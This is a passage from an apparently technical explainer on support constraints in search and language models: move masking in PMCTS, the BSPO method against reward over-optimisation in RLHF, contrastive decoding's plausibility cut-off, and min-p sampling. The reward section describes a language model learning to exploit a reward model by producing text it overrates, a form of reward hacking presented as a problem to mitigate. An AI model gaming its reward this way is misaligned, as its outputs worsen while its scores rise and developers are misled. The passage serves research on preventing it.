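| 30 unvisited moves together | 0.30 | 0.1 (guess) | 17.9% | 0% |

Without the mask, a program sampling from this policy would make an unexamined move more than one time in six. Oren and colleagues accept that the guesses are sound for improving a policy, but warn that acting on them can be catastrophic in games where a single bad move loses the game.

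This problem is related to the one in Skat, because the program has no evidence about the particular move. But the guess is a middling value rather than an inflated one. In the example, no unvisited move looks better than A, and the danger comes from the combined probability of all 30. The mask matters less when the program takes the most likely move, as PMCTS did in its test matches, because A is the most likely with or without the mask.

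Like the game counts in Edelkamp's Skat tables, visit counts directly measure how much evidence there is for a move's value, and a program with more time can visit more moves. But requiring only one visit is a weak test, because the network's evaluation of the resulting position may be wrong.

PMCTS uses an unmasked policy, which keeps the guessed values, as its training target. It also samples its first eight moves in training games from this policy. This presumably helps it keep exploring. PMCTS matched or outperformed two established methods of parallel search in chess, Go and several other tasks. The mask's contribution is unclear, because the team's step-by-step test on a small Go board added five other mechanisms but not the mask.

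### Language models that exploit a reward model

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's responses to prompts. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one, then use its scores as rewards to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

As training proceeds, the language model produces text that is less and less like the responses in the reward model's data. The reward model must extrapolate to score this text, and the language model learns to write whatever the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The same reward model scores each new attempt, so trying the overrated text does not correct the error the way real-world practice would for a robot.

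*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of support to this problem. Its method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, and the prompt plus the text so far as the state. The behaviour policy β is the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training data. A token is supported if β(a|s) is above zero.

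Since a network never outputs a probability of exactly zero, BSPO in practice requires one above 0.0001. This absolute threshold is a thousand times lower than the one in Skat, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens rather than seven declarations.

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's token-prediction output with a score. Dai and colleagues keep both outputs and train them together, so one network supplies both the rewards and the imitation probabilities. Its reward predictions were about as accurate as a standard reward model's.

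A response counts as unsupported if it contains one unsupported token. If each token has a 0.2% chance of being unsupported, 45% of 300-token responses will be unsupported.

To check whether this label identifies unreliable scores, the team collected responses from three ordinary training runs. They paired each response with one from the initial language model and tested whether the reward model preferred the same response as a larger "gold" model, which stood in for human judgement. The reward model agreed on 72–76% of pairs with supported responses and 58–62% of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50%. The unfamiliar tokens may not explain the whole difference, because unsupported responses were more common later in training, when the language model had also been under more pressure to exploit the reward model's errors.

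### How behaviour-supported regularisation changes the values

BSPO trains the value of each token towards

r + γE[Q(s′,a′)] if β(a|s) > 0, and Q_min otherwise

The expectation is over the language model's own next tokens, and Q_min is the lowest possible return. Like supported value regularisation, this lowers only the values of unsupported actions. Dai and colleagues proved that with exact values and an exact β, the policy improves at every step until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

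The practical version estimates the value of the text so far. If the latest token is unsupported, the target for that value is −15. Suppose the text is worth 5 before an unsupported token, and the reward model would give the finished response 9. Ordinary training would treat the token as 4 points better than expected. If the text including the token is valued at −15, a one-step estimate rates the token 20 points worse than expected. The language model can still produce the token but learns to avoid it.

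In the main experiments, the gold model had 8 billion parameters and learned from 57,000 pairs of responses. It relabelled 30,000 examples as training data for three smaller reward models, with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model. They compared BSPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with four existing remedies, including a KL penalty and two ways of combining four reward models.

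With most of the other methods, the small reward model's score kept rising while the gold model's score fell. BSPO raised both scores with all three reward models and reached the highest gold score. Under ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply as over-optimisation began, but with BSPO it stayed low. BSPO also kept improving at distances from the initial model where the KL penalty alone had already failed. Its published procedure also includes a KL penalty, so the comparison with the penalty alone best shows what the support rule adds.

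A more realistic test used a reward model trained on the original preference data, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The table shows how often each method's responses beat the initial language model's.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

PPO ended up worse than the model it started from, although its reward kept rising.

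BSPO did not need a precise threshold. It worked well at 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, but improved more slowly at 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. Dai and colleagues suggest that a threshold of 10⁻³ wrongly excluded some familiar tokens, while 10⁻⁷ let some unfamiliar ones through. BSPO also did better than the other methods when 15% of the reward model's labels were wrong, though every method did worse than with clean labels.

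A major limitation is that models did all the judging, and Dai and colleagues note that human preferences vary more. They also assume a well-trained reward model. A response made entirely of supported tokens can still score too high, and the reward model disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the pairs with supported responses. For an unfamiliar prompt, the reward model may not be able to score any response reliably.

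### Contrastive decoding

A related cut-off applies when a trained language model generates text. Always taking the likeliest token tends to produce repetitive text, and small models repeat themselves even more than large ones. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, therefore favour tokens that a large model, the expert, considers much more likely than a small one, the amateur. The score of a token x is

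log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x)

This score is unreliable for very improbable tokens. In one example about Barack Obama's birth, the token "Net-Message" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. It made no sense there, but it had the highest score, 10.6, well above that of the correct continuation, "1961". Training hardly constrains such a ratio, because changing a token's probability from one of these tiny values to the other barely affects the loss.

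Li and colleagues therefore consider only tokens for which

p_expert(x) ≥ α max p_expert(w)

where the maximum runs over all tokens w, and α is 0.1. Dividing both sides by the maximum gives the relative threshold of discrete BCQ, with α in place of τ. The only difference is that BCQ requires the ratio to be above the threshold, while this rule also accepts equality. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) writes the same rule in terms of raw scores: a token's score must be at least the highest score plus log α. For α = 0.1, that means within 2.3 of the highest.

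The cut-off addresses nearly the same problem as the one in the Skat program, but the expert supplies both the filter and half of the score, whereas the Skat program uses separate networks for filtering and scoring.

The rule also corrects the opposite error, in which a good token scores too low. After "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006, and many bad continuations score higher. With α = 0.1, any other token would need a probability of about 0.099 to be allowed. That is impossible when "orn" has 0.99, so the program has to complete "unicorn". The relative threshold's strictness is useful here, though it would have been a drawback in Skat.

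Human evaluators judged contrastive decoding's text more coherent 2.6 times as often as they did text from nucleus sampling, a common method that draws from the most likely tokens. Li and colleagues found α = 0.1 robust across several kinds of text, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the need to tune α as a drawback. *LoopCD* (2026) adopts the same constraint for models that run the same layers repeatedly, again to avoid implausible tokens with high contrast scores.

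Recent evidence suggests that the filter sometimes contributes more to the results than the score it protects. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that are not there. Three popular remedies run the same model a second time with a noisy image, a misleading instruction or most of the useful image information removed, and favour tokens that are more likely in the normal run than in the altered one.

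Bendre and colleagues kept the plausibility constraint but removed the contrast. As they raised the threshold, the sampled captions became more like those from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Greedy decoding alone accounted for most of the improvement reported for the three methods. When they replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size and kept the constraint, scores stayed the same or improved.

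They also examined yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the image. A useful contrast should penalize a false "yes" more than a true one. The noisy-image method did this in 52.3% of random pairs, which is not clearly different from chance.

These results resemble those of discrete BCQ on Atari, where the filter prevented collapse but the learned values improved little on imitation in most games. They do not show that contrast is useless in ordinary text generation. In a comparison that included greedy decoding, Li and colleagues found that contrastive decoding with a much smaller amateur model produced more coherent and less repetitive text.

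### Min-p sampling

Min-p sampling uses the same relative threshold without a contrast score. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of that of the most likely token, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws one token at random. Its purpose is therefore closer to DeepNash's. If implausible tokens have a combined probability of 2% at each step, plain sampling will pick at least one of them in 98% of 200-token texts, and the rest of the text must continue from it.

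The threshold's effect depends on whether the program applies it before or after adjusting the probabilities for temperature. Many programs have a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common. Applying a relative threshold of α after this step is equivalent to applying a threshold of αᵀ to the original probabilities. With α = 0.1 and T = 2, the program keeps tokens whose original probability is at least a hundredth of the top token's, instead of a tenth.

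Without the contrast, Bendre and colleagues' method is equivalent to min-p sampling with the threshold applied before the temperature. Their results therefore suggest that min-p can make image captions more accurate than plain sampling does, mainly by making the output more like greedy decoding. A user who cares only about accuracy could use greedy decoding instead. Whether min-p is the better choice depends on the value of its more varied text, which a count of invented objects doesn't measure.
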